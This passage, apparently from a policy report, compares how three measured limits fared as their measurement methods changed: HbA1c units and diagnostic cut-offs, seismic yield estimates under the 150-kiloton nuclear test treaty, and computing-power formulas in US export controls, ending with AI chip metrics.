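The IFCC solved this by changing the unit to millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin (mmol/mol), so that 5.3% became 53. A doctor could easily misread 5.3% as an excellent result on the old scale, but nobody would mistake 53 for an old percentage. In May 2007 the American and European diabetes associations, the International Diabetes Federation and the IFCC agreed on a consensus statement in Milan. The statement made the IFCC method the only valid anchor for the test and asked laboratories everywhere to report both the new unit and the old percentage, calculated with the master equation. Haigh (2007) reported that guidelines were also to express their treatment goals in both.

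The statement also provided for a third number, the patient's estimated average blood sugar, if a study then under way met its criteria. The study met its accuracy target but had excluded children and included few Asian patients. When the organisations met again in 2009, they left the estimate out of their recommendations.

New Zealand's laboratories reported both units from August 2009 and only mmol/mol from October 2011. Preparation began in 2003, when a chemist explained the coming method to the country's diabetes physicians, years before a date or a new unit had been set. Florkowski and colleagues credit this consultation for the lack of protest. They also note that when both numbers are reported, people may read only the one they already know. New Zealand had announced from the start that laboratories would stop reporting the old number after two years, so doctors had a reason to learn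 the new one.

British laboratories followed a similar timetable, and Rigby, Atkin and colleagues (2013) studied 13,197 patients there in *Glycemic Control in the 12 Months following a Change to SI Hemoglobin*. Median HbA1c was 7.5% in the year before the old unit disappeared and 7.5% in the year after. Patients with results above 8% improved by the same small amount whichever unit their doctors had seen. The study shows that a carefully prepared change of unit did no measurable harm within a year. English and Lenters-Westra take it as proof that new units did less harm than lower percentages would have done, but it cannot show that, because no group of patients received lower percentages.

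The United States kept the percentage instead. Japan, whose own scale read about 0.4 points lower than NGSP's, moved to NGSP values and has used only those in clinics since April 2014. Japan's choice lost less than English and Lenters-Westra suggest when they call it a scientific step back, because the major manufacturers now calibrate their instruments to the IFCC method and convert the result. An American patient's 7% therefore also comes from the IFCC method. The laboratory networks keep measuring shared samples to check that the master equation still holds.

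### From treatment to diagnosis

Better agreement between test results made it possible to use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes as well. The American Diabetes Association endorsed this use with a limit of 6.5%, or 48 mmol/mol. The World Health Organization did the same in 2011, on conditions that included strict quality checks and calibration to the international reference.

Diagnosis requires a more accurate test than monitoring does. The IFCC's quality target allows a total error of 5 mmol/mol at a true value of 50. A laboratory could meet that target and still report such a sample as 45, below the limit for diagnosis, or 55, above the usual treatment target. English and Lenters-Westra warn that even a small bias could put millions of people in the wrong category. By this report's definition, the test may be mature enough to monitor a patient but not yet to diagnose one from a single reading.

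Even rounding can matter at the limit. A result of 47 mmol/mol converts to 6.45%, which a laboratory rounds to 6.5%. On a report with both units, the same blood sample would then meet the limit in percent but not in mmol/mol.

New Zealand set its own diagnostic limit at 50 mmol/mol, about 6.7% on the old scale. Its diabetes society wanted fewer false diagnoses and a number that was easy to remember. It accepted that the test might miss up to 30% of the people who would be identified by a glucose tolerance test, which tracks blood sugar after a sweet drink. A change of unit usually leaves stringency unchanged, but this one came with a looser limit. The society said so openly and advised retesting people just below the limit within 6 to 12 months.

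### What better chemistry cannot fix

Even an accurately measured HbA1c can mislead a doctor about a patient's blood sugar. NGSP warns that inherited haemoglobin variants and conditions that affect how long red cells live can produce falsely high or low results. When red cells die early, for example, their haemoglobin has less time to collect glucose, so the reading is too low. A recent transfusion can also distort the result, and *Whole Blood Donation Affects the Interpretation of Hemoglobin A1c* found that giving blood can too.

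The relationship between HbA1c and average blood sugar also varies among people without any of these conditions. The University of Gothenburg's *Different monitoring techniques for blood glucose control can give different results* describes a patient with type 1 diabetes whose HbA1c is at the target of 52 mmol/mol, but whose average blood sugar would normally produce a reading of 60. A doctor who looks only at HbA1c may undertreat this patient. The opposite mismatch can lead to overtreatment and hypoglycaemia. These are failures of validity, which more exact calibration can't fix. Sensors that track blood sugar continuously can reveal the mismatch, and English and Lenters-Westra think these sensors may one day replace HbA1c, although researchers have far less evidence linking sensor readings to patients' long-term health.

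### Why the target survived

The 7% target outlasted the laboratory method used to set it because it was based on patient outcomes. Bio-Rex 70 measured the wrong mixture of substances, but patients with lower readings had kept healthier eyes, and later discoveries about the mixture could not change that. AI thresholds have no comparable record of outcomes to support them.

The close linear relationship between the two methods' results was just as important. Because both methods ranked patients in nearly the same order, a formula could convert the target from one to the other. If they had often ranked patients differently, no formula would have worked, and researchers would have had to remeasure stored blood from the trial or run a new trial.

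It also helped that the threshold was clinical, not legal. A patient at 7.1% has not broken the law, and doctors now adjust the target for age, other illnesses and how long someone has had diabetes. They can also disregard a doubtful reading and order a different test. A 1998 European directive requires test manufacturers to trace their calibration to the best available reference method, which for HbA1c is now the IFCC's, but leaves the treatment target to doctors.

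## Nuclear test yields: the 150-kiloton limit, 1974 to 1990

Chemists could relate the old HbA1c scale to the new one by running both tests on the same blood. The United States had no such common sample when it began checking Soviet nuclear tests against a treaty limit. For 12 years it had no Soviet explosion whose size its own experts had confirmed at the test site. During that time it accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, based on a disputed formula.

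President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. The treaty banned the two countries from conducting underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy that an explosion releases, and a kiloton is 10¹² calories, or roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a yield of about 13 kilotons.

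The hope was that designers would develop fewer large warheads if they could not test them. But the choice of 150 kilotons had little to do with what seismologists could measure. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) report that the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. They think 150 was chosen mainly because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. The limit took effect only in April 1976, and both countries could test larger weapons until then. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that American tests in this period had supplied enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles. Yield was therefore a weak proxy for progress in weapons design, although the two governments argued almost entirely about how to measure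 yield.

### Two provisions for error

In a protocol to the treaty, the two countries agreed to exchange geological data and the yields of two past explosions from each geologically distinct testing area. With these calibration data, each side could have determined how strongly the other's ground transmitted seismic waves. But the exchange was to begin only after ratification. President Jimmy Carter did not pursue ratification, because he wanted a complete test ban instead. In the 1980s some senators withheld their support because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, and without ratification the United States did not receive the data that might have resolved those doubts.

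The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, objected in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) that Moscow could supply false yields in the exchange. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress on technology, reported in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that many experts shared this worry.

The second provision dealt with accidents. Designers cannot predict a weapon's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. This "whoops" clause was an early kind of tolerance band, but it was incomplete. Nobody put a number on "slight", and the clause covered only weapons that exploded with more force than planned, not a legal explosion that appeared on a foreign seismometer to exceed the limit.

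### From a seismogram to a yield

The most accurate way to find a yield is to analyse the radioactive products of the explosion, but this requires access to the test site and can reveal how the weapon works. The United States had no access to Soviet test sites, so it relied on seismometers outside the Soviet Union, often thousands of kilometres from the explosion. They recorded P waves, which are pressure waves that travel through the Earth's interior as sound travels through air.

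An analyst first turned the recording into a magnitude:

m = log(A/T) + C

Here A is the size of the ground movement, T is the time that one cycle of the wave takes, and C corrects for the distance to the explosion. The analyst averaged the magnitudes from many stations and then found the yield, Y, from a second relation, which OTA gives in general form:

m = a + b log Y + site correction

The US government kept its values of a and b secret. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, later published his own for part of Shagan River, the main Soviet site for large tests, in eastern Kazakhstan. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives the relation as:

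m = 4.483 + 0.787 log Y

Because magnitude varies with the logarithm of yield, a small error in magnitude causes a large error in the yield estimate. Overstating the magnitude by 0.1 makes the estimate about 34% too high.

An explosion in Nevada, where the United States tested its own weapons, produces a P-wave magnitude about 0.35 lower than an equal explosion in similar rock at Shagan River. An analyst who ignores this difference goes wrong as follows:

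1. The Soviet Union explodes exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.483 + (0.787 × 2.176), or about 6.196.
2. The analyst uses the Nevada relation, in which the constant is 4.483 − 0.35 = 4.133.
3. The analyst therefore calculates log Y as (6.196 − 4.133)/0.787, or about 2.621, which gives a yield of about 418 kilotons.

A legal test would appear to have almost three times the permitted yield. More stations or better seismometers would not help, because every recording would contain the same error.

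### Hot rock under Nevada

The difference comes from the rock deep beneath the two sites. Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the Earth's crust is still deforming. The rock below it is unusually hot, may be partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Eastern Kazakhstan is geologically old and stable, and the cold, solid rock beneath it absorbs much less.

American scientists had a warning of this well before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also pointed to hot rock under much of the western United States.

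Seismologists could check the explanation with surface waves, which travel through the Earth's outer layers and largely miss the hot rock. If absorption was the cause, Soviet and Nevada explosions with equal surface waves should differ in their P waves, and they did, by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. This was good evidence because the two measures were partly independent.

### The correction of 1977

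When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that its yield formula needed a correction for the test site. But van der Vink and Paine report that the panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure it did not underestimate Soviet yields.

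With half of Sykes's 0.35 correction, the United States would still have estimated a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 250 kilotons. To be estimated at 150 kilotons or less, a test could have been no larger than about 90 kilotons, or 54 with no correction. Although the treaty limit never changed, the largest test the Soviet Union could conduct without arousing American suspicion depended on a formula that the United States kept secret and revised on its own.

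The panel accepted more false alarms to miss fewer violations. That is reasonable for an intelligence service that wants early warning of a threat, but a legal accusation requires the most likely value and an honest statement of its error. The government used the same estimates for both purposes. It increased the correction several times over the following decade as the evidence improved, and each increase lowered the estimated yields of past tests.

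The Heritage Foundation thought the correction was a political favour to Moscow. In its account, the Carter administration adopted a method that halved the yield estimates because it did not want to confront the Soviet Union. Heritage's best argument compared Soviet tests with each other, so it did not depend on the size of the correction. Waves from two explosions at the same site pass through the same rock, so an analyst can compare the explosions without knowing how much the rock absorbs. (Doctors had relied on HbA1c in the same way, to follow one patient at one laboratory.) Heritage maintained that Soviet tests after 1978 were about twice as strong as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests were near the limit, the later ones were near 300 kilotons. For the later ones to be legal, the Soviet Union must have spent nearly three years testing at no more than half the permitted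 yield, which Heritage did not believe.

OTA agreed the largest tests had grown, but pointed out that tests at the Kazakh site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. Some analysts also thought the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests there from the Arctic. Later estimates make the innocent explanation look more likely. Sykes found no explosion above 120 kilotons at Shagan River between July 1973 and June 1979, so the increase was real but seems to have started from a low level.

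### Likely violation, or a cluster at the limit?

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Several seismologists disagreed. Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, had calculated yields for the largest tests from 1976 to 1982 and found that the top seven were nearly identical, all close to 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for the geology of the two sites.

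A cluster of tests at the top of the range suggests that a country is observing some limit, but does not by itself show what the limit is. If the correction were too small, the same cluster would appear at 250 kilotons. Surface-wave measurements placed it near 150. An explosion can distort these waves by releasing stress already stored in the rock, so Sykes and Cifuentes calibrated their method on explosions where this effect was small.

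Because yield estimates are imprecise, a country that obeys a limit will sometimes seem to break it. OTA calculated that if the Soviet Union tested 20 weapons at exactly 150 kilotons, and American estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, there was a 92% chance that at least one would be estimated at 225 kilotons or more. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 were estimated at above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many were estimated to exceed the limit.

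An uncertainty of a factor of two means that 95% of readings fall between half and twice the true yield. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate in 1987 that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore have a yield as high as 300. OTA called this misleading, because the chance of a 300-kiloton test reading 150 or less was under 1 in 40. It put the chance of two such tests in a row both reading that low at about 1 in 1,600.

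The second figure understates the risk. OTA obtained it by multiplying 1/40 by 1/40, which is correct only if the two errors are independent. But OTA attributed most of the uncertainty to the lack of calibration at the Soviet site, and an error in the site correction would push every reading in the same direction. If that error made the readings too low, a country could have repeatedly tested above the limit without the readings showing it. Barker exaggerated the danger from a single test, but neither side could rule out a consistent error until somebody calibrated the site.

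### How accurate could the estimates become?

OTA described two ways to improve the estimates. The first was to combine P waves with other kinds of seismic wave. If three methods each have an uncertainty factor of 2 and their errors are independent, the combined factor is 2 raised to the power 1/√3, or about 1.5. Combining methods reduces random error but not any error they share in the site correction. The second was to calibrate the site with explosions of known yield, which reduces that shared error.

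| Method | Uncertainty factor | 95% range for a reading of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| P waves alone, as in 1974 | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Several kinds of wave, site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 | 94 to 240 (at 1.6) |
| Several kinds of wave, site calibrated | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| Cable beside the explosion | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

The Reagan administration preferred the last of these, a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the weapon and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. This gives the speed of the shock wave, which is greater for larger explosions. A one-metre error in the distance between the cable and the weapon changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

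Van der Vink and Paine argue that CORRTEX, which officials described as a direct measurement, infers yield from the motion of the surrounding rock, as seismic methods do. They add that its stated accuracy applied only to kinds of rock in which the United States had experience. CORRTEX also requires the host's cooperation and foreign staff at every test, so it cannot detect a secret explosion. OTA thought it was best used to calibrate the Soviet test site, after which seismometers alone could estimate yields.

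Meanwhile, the standard for adequate measurement had changed. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered a factor of two good enough because they thought monitors would notice a sustained series of illegal tests and a single test would gain the Soviet Union little. By the late 1980s the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, and OTA notes that many people suspected it had chosen this number because CORRTEX could meet it. A better instrument can justify a stricter standard, but the administration still needed to answer the earlier argument about military advantage.

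### The joint experiments and ratification

In July 1987 the Soviet Union proposed that each country measure an explosion at the other's test site. The two governments carried out these Joint Verification Experiments in 1988, using explosions they had agreed would be between 100 and 150 kilotons.

The Soviet explosion took place on 14 September. The *New York Times* reported that the American team's on-site instruments measured 115 kilotons and the Soviet team's measured 122. Sykes and a colleague found these values consistent with the relation they already used for Shagan River, which included the larger site correction. The on-site measurements were much stronger evidence than more recordings from distant stations would have been, because the cable readings did not depend on how the rock beneath Kazakhstan absorbed P waves.

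For the American explosion in Nevada, the *Washington Post* reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, according to van der Vink and Paine. The Soviet news agency TASS put the yield at 140 kilotons, based on distant Soviet seismometers. The State Department declared that the test complied with the treaty. This was a sensible interpretation because the excess was well within the CORRTEX method's known error. OTA had urged the same interpretation for Soviet tests with slightly high readings.

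Both governments kept the official results secret, which limited what other scientists could learn from them. But in 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests. Estimates for four of these tests, based on recordings from Norway of a type of seismic wave that travels through the Earth's crust, were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published yields. Sykes also found that several of the published values agreed closely with a relation he had built without them, so large-scale falsification seems unlikely.

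In February 1990, the Bush administration reported to Congress that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, but it no longer called them likely violations. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September, with the limit still at 150 kilotons, and ratification followed on 11 December 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* describes a new protocol that allowed both seismic and cable measurements of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and on-site inspection of those above 35.

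With better calibration, Sykes estimated that the largest Soviet tests under the treaty clustered around 138 kilotons. Five estimates were still above the limit, at 157 to 170 kilotons, but measurement error could explain all of them. Sykes conceded that the method could not rule out a breach of 10% or less, but it could confidently identify a test of more than about 190 kilotons. The only test of that size at Shagan River took place in 1973, before the treaty.

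### Was the uncertainty a pretext?

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who wanted to continue nuclear testing exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Neither was neutral, because van der Vink had directed OTA's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site. Sykes had also sat on OTA's advisory panel, so the administration's main critics are not independent sources.

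Their best evidence comes from opponents of a test ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed CORRTEX's limitations because time spent on it would delay demands for a complete ban. The Heritage Foundation said it would oppose the treaty even with effective verification, because it believed the United States needed to test larger weapons. The administration's conduct also fits the charge. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while officials complained that seismologists had no data from there.

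The claim is weaker for the earlier years. A scientific panel chose the small correction in 1977, under Carter, who wanted to end all testing. His decision not to seek ratification was also political, and it delayed the exchange of calibration data, as later opposition did. The Reagan administration also agreed to the joint experiments that reduced the uncertainty. Its officials exaggerated a real problem and turned down some chances to solve it.

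### Agreeing beforehand how to read an error

In 1974 the negotiators agreed what to do if a weapon exploded with more force than its designers intended. They did not agree how far above 150 kilotons a reading had to be to count as evidence of a breach, or who would decide the correction for test-site geology. By the time these questions mattered, any answer would either clear the Soviet Union or condemn it, and each side dismissed the other's science as politics.

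OTA compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Police do not fine a driver measured at 58.7, which exceeds the limit by the same proportion as 160 kilotons exceeds 150, but they do fine one measured at 65. By this standard, a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. Publishing such a figure would have tempted a country to cheat by testing at 170 kilotons, but random error makes that risky because the yield could easily be measured at over 200. Negotiators can also set the limit low enough that a small excess brings little military advantage.

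They could also have started the calibration in 1976, when both countries began to observe the limit, instead of waiting for ratification. An independent check on the yields would have been essential, because each country had a reason to misreport its own. A regulator would face the same difficulty with AI companies that report capability on their own scales, and agreeing on a common calibration would be far easier before any company's model is close to the limit.

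## Computer export controls: successive formulas for computing power

The 150-kiloton limit stayed fixed for 16 years while scientists kept revising how they estimated yields. Almost the opposite happened with computer export controls. The United States raised its limit on computing speed seven times between 1993 and 2002 but kept the same measure of speed from 1991 to 2006, even though its own experts had concluded by 2000 that the measure was no longer valid.

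Western allies began restricting technology sales to the Soviet bloc in 1949, through a committee called CoCom. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, describe how the policy spread to supercomputers. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main manufacturers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and the voluntary Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself which exports to license.

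A licence requirement lets a government ask who is buying a computer, and why, before it leaves the country. Officials worried most about weapons design, codebreaking and military command. But speed was only a proxy for military usefulness, since the designers of the first atomic bombs had used slide rules. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), cites an Energy Department study of what fast computers add to a nuclear programme. According to the study, the benefit depended on the weapon's complexity and, even more, on data from past nuclear tests. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned testing, while a country building a simple first bomb would need only personal computers.

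### Counting theoretical operations

The Commerce Department, which issues the licences, adopted a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance in 1991. Its unit was the MTOPS, or one million theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the department's export control agency, sets out the calculation:

1. For each computing element, typically an arithmetic unit, find the rate R at which it can carry out operations, in millions per second.
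2. Adjust for word length, WL, which is the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The element's theoretical performance is TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96), so 64-bit operations count in full and 32-bit operations count as two-thirds. Use the word length that gives the highest result.
3. Combine the elements, starting with the fastest: CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ.

The coefficient C accounts for the difficulty of making many elements work together. It is 0.75 for elements that share memory. For elements connected only by data channels, it falls in steps from 0.75 to 0.30 as their number grows, and it can be lower still if the channels are slow.

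Suppose a chip has four elements, each performing 2,000 million 64-bit operations per second. Its rating is 2,000 + (3 × 0.75 × 2,000), or 6,500 MTOPS. A server in which 32 of these chips share memory has 128 elements and a rating of 2,000 + (127 × 0.75 × 2,000), or 192,500 MTOPS. The example is invented but realistic, because McLoughlin and Fergusson give 6,500 MTOPS for Intel's Itanium chip and 190,000 MTOPS for a server with 32 Itanium chips.

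An exporter could work out the rating from the manufacturer's certified figures without switching the machine on, so two exporters with the same data sheet should have reached the same answer. The rating's weak point was its validity as a measure of real performance. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), MTOPS ignored how fast a processor could fetch data from memory and how fast data moved inside the computer. Officials, manufacturers and academics met in December 1997 to review the measure and found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. They thought MTOPS was still usable for single processors but recommended reviewing any such measure every two years.

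MTOPS also measured one machine at a time, while buyers were learning to connect many cheap computers into a cluster. By 1999, people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that anyone could buy. When the licence threshold for China and Russia reached 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, a buyer could assemble two and a half times that from machines that needed no licence.

Experts disagreed about how well a cluster could substitute for a purpose-built parallel machine. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best of these machines, and that connecting the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost. A Defense Department study of October 2001 nevertheless concluded that clusters did not match the overall capabilities of a purpose-built machine. Both findings can hold because a cluster is much better at problems that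 divide into independent parts than at others, a difference that could not be shown by a single MTOPS figure.

### The licence line, 1996 to 2002

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier contained about 50 countries that the administration considered a risk, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. At first, computers exported to these countries needed a licence if their computing power exceeded a threshold, which was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

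| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The usually cited starting threshold of 7,000 MTOPS applied only to civilian buyers. Between 1996 and 2002, the threshold rose 27-fold for them, doubling about every 15 months on average, and 95-fold for military buyers, doubling about every 11 months. Most of the increase came after August 2000, when the threshold rose almost sevenfold in 17 months.

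The separate limits for civilian and military buyers depended on knowing who the buyer was, and the 1996 rules made exporters responsible for finding out. GAO thought this was especially difficult in China, where telling a civilian buyer from a military one could require information that only the US government had. After the rules changed, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. The single limit of August 2000 removed the need to distinguish civilian from military buyers by raising the military limit above the previous civilian one.

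The increases were a relief to most exporters, as the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that other Wassenaar members complained when the United States went to 190,000 MTOPS on its own while the Wassenaar control level was still 28,000. Commerce replied that the official American threshold was also still 28,000 and that faster machines merely qualified for an exception. GAO answered that an exporter who no longer needed a licence would see no difference between an exception and a higher threshold.

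### Availability or danger?

Congress had tried to make the president justify each increase. A 1998 defence act required a report on whether computers between the old and new thresholds were available abroad, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect US national security. GAO reviewed these justifications and repeatedly found that the administration had relied on which computers were, or soon would be, on the market, and had said too little about military uses and their effect on national security.

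The pattern predated the act. The 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study, which judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO found no empirical analysis to support these judgments. The researchers also lacked the data to assess what China or Russia could do with such machines, and the government did not assess the threat itself. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, although a government-commissioned study listed 172 that ran on computers at or below the new threshold.

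The 2002 increase had the weakest evidence. The president's report predicted that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 Itanium chips early that year, which would make 190,000 MTOPS widely available. GAO contacted all ten in May and found that only Unisys was making one. The forecast came from industry, and Commerce had not done the formal study of foreign availability that its regulations provide for. Computers at or below the new threshold could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

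The manufacturers argued that foreign rivals would capture the Chinese market if the threshold stayed the same, and that export earnings paid for the research that kept American technology ahead. GAO's figures suggest that the threshold's immediate cost to them was small. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one, and Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India.

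Commerce insisted that it had consulted widely and that clusters and mass-produced chips had made high performance hard to control, even if the market had developed more slowly than expected. The State Department acknowledged the gaps in the president's report but disagreed with GAO about how much they mattered. It pointed out that if 98% of military computing already fell below the threshold, the controls were protecting very little. The American weapons laboratories were moving to clusters, and a country without a licensed machine could do most of the same work a little more slowly.

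The State Department had the better argument about what the controls could still achieve. A licence requirement does little good if the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere. But that argument depends on accurate evidence of availability, and the forecast for 2002 was wrong. It also doesn't address how dangerous the computers were. An Energy Department review in 2001 had found that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The threshold of 190,000 MTOPS marked the limit of what officials believed they could control, as Defense officials told GAO.

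### Weighted teraflops

The same 1998 act made MTOPS hard to replace by writing the unit into law. A president could raise the limit by sending Congress a report, but Commerce believed dropping the unit required new legislation. Partly for this reason, the United States told its Wassenaar partners in December 2001 that it could not support a European proposal to abolish the MTOPS limit. For several years, officials could therefore respond to a failing measure only by raising the limit.

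Replacing MTOPS was also difficult. One option was to count processors, but experts could not agree on what a processor was. Another was to run a standard test program, but the result would depend on the operating system, and some manufacturers warned that designers would get round any test the government chose. A third was to require export licences only for machines fast enough for the published list of the world's 500 fastest computers. This threshold would rise automatically as technology improved, but it would have no more connection to military danger than MTOPS did.

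In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed on a new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. For each processor, one finds the peak rate R at which it can add and multiply numbers of 64 bits or more, then multiplies by a weight W and adds up the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The unit is the weighted teraflops (WT), one trillion weighted operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The new licence threshold for China, Russia and the other third-tier countries was 0.75 WT.

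The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for the change. Makers of cheap chips had added fast operations on short numbers for sound and video, which could make a machine look up to twice as capable at scientific work as it was. MTOPS also did not distinguish ordinary computers from vector supercomputers, which mattered more for national security. The new formula was simpler and focused on the machines that the United States and Japan could still control. The Bureau deliberately left out computers joined by ordinary networks, and it set the 0.75 threshold to account for the clusters that China already had.

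The weights build a policy judgement into the measure. The bureau called 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how other machines performed compared with vector ones. The weights also create a sharp boundary, because a vector processor is defined as having at least eight vector registers, which hold its rows of numbers. A processor with seven would get a third of the weight, though it would be nearly as fast.

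### Moving the number and changing the measure

Raising a limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS deliberately loosens the control, while replacing MTOPS with a better formula corrects the measurement and can, in principle, leave the control about as strict as before. The 2006 rule both loosened the control and corrected the measurement, and the server from the earlier example shows how much it did of each.

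The server's 128 elements together perform 256 billion 64-bit operations per second, or 0.256 teraflops. With the ordinary weight of 0.3, it scores about 0.077 WT. The old formula rated it at 192,500 MTOPS, just over the old licence threshold, but its score under the new formula is a tenth of the new threshold. A vector machine with the same arithmetic speed would score 0.23 WT, a little under a third of the new threshold.

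No conversion rule like the one for HbA1c could have kept the limit equally strict for both machines, because the old formula rated them the same and the new one deliberately rates the vector machine three times as high. The change of formula explains only the gap between 0.077 and 0.23. A limit of 0.23 would have been as strict as before for this vector machine, while allowing ordinary machines up to three times as fast as before. Raising the limit to 0.75 relaxed it by a further factor of more than three, which had nothing to do with better measurement.

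The bureau used a more neutral conversion for several minor thresholds. It found a chip whose MTOPS rating matched the old threshold, applied the new formula to that chip and rounded up the result. The lowest threshold, 6 MTOPS, matched Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s and became 0.00001 WT. Another, 12,000 MTOPS, became 0.003 WT. At that rate, 190,000 MTOPS would have become about 0.05 WT. The rule's table instead lists 0.75 WT for exporting a computer and 0.1 WT for sharing the technology to develop one. It also converts one threshold of 28,000 MTOPS to 0.002 WT, less than the 0.003 WT that replaced 12,000 MTOPS, so that limit probably became stricter.

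The bureau said that the main change relaxed the controls and that it expected about 90% fewer applications over the next six months. But it presented the new values as one package, so a reader could not tell which part of the change came from the formula and which from a decision to allow more exports.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised the choice of 0.75 as the threshold but took no position on the formula. In 2000, GAO had asked for a replacement for MTOPS. The 2006 report found that officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 over other values. They had relied partly on the list of the 500 fastest computers, whose entries come from the owners and manufacturers. Under the new threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence.

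The Defense Department answered that such machines last only three to six years and many of the 29 were already becoming obsolete. It called a full list of military uses impractical and said it had instead examined 94 computers used for American military and nuclear research. GAO replied that a machine too old for the Defense Department could still be useful to another country's weapons designers. It added that if the law's requirements were impractical, the administration should have asked Congress to change them.

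### AI chips

The 2006 formula counts a processor as zero if it cannot handle 64-bit numbers. That made sense for simulating explosions, but developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, the kind of arithmetic that the formula was meant to exclude. When the United States began restricting AI chips in October 2022, it therefore needed another measure, now called total processing performance (TPP). This multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. (TPP rates the speed of hardware, whereas the thresholds in AI laws apply to training compute.)

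The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that each scored below the line, much as earlier buyers had built clusters.

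Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400 for chips of its density. Its arithmetic was much slower than that of Nvidia's best chips, so Nvidia was partly complying with the rule, not only gaming it. But the H20 had very fast memory, which matters greatly for running a finished AI model. TPP leaves out memory speed, as MTOPS did three decades earlier.

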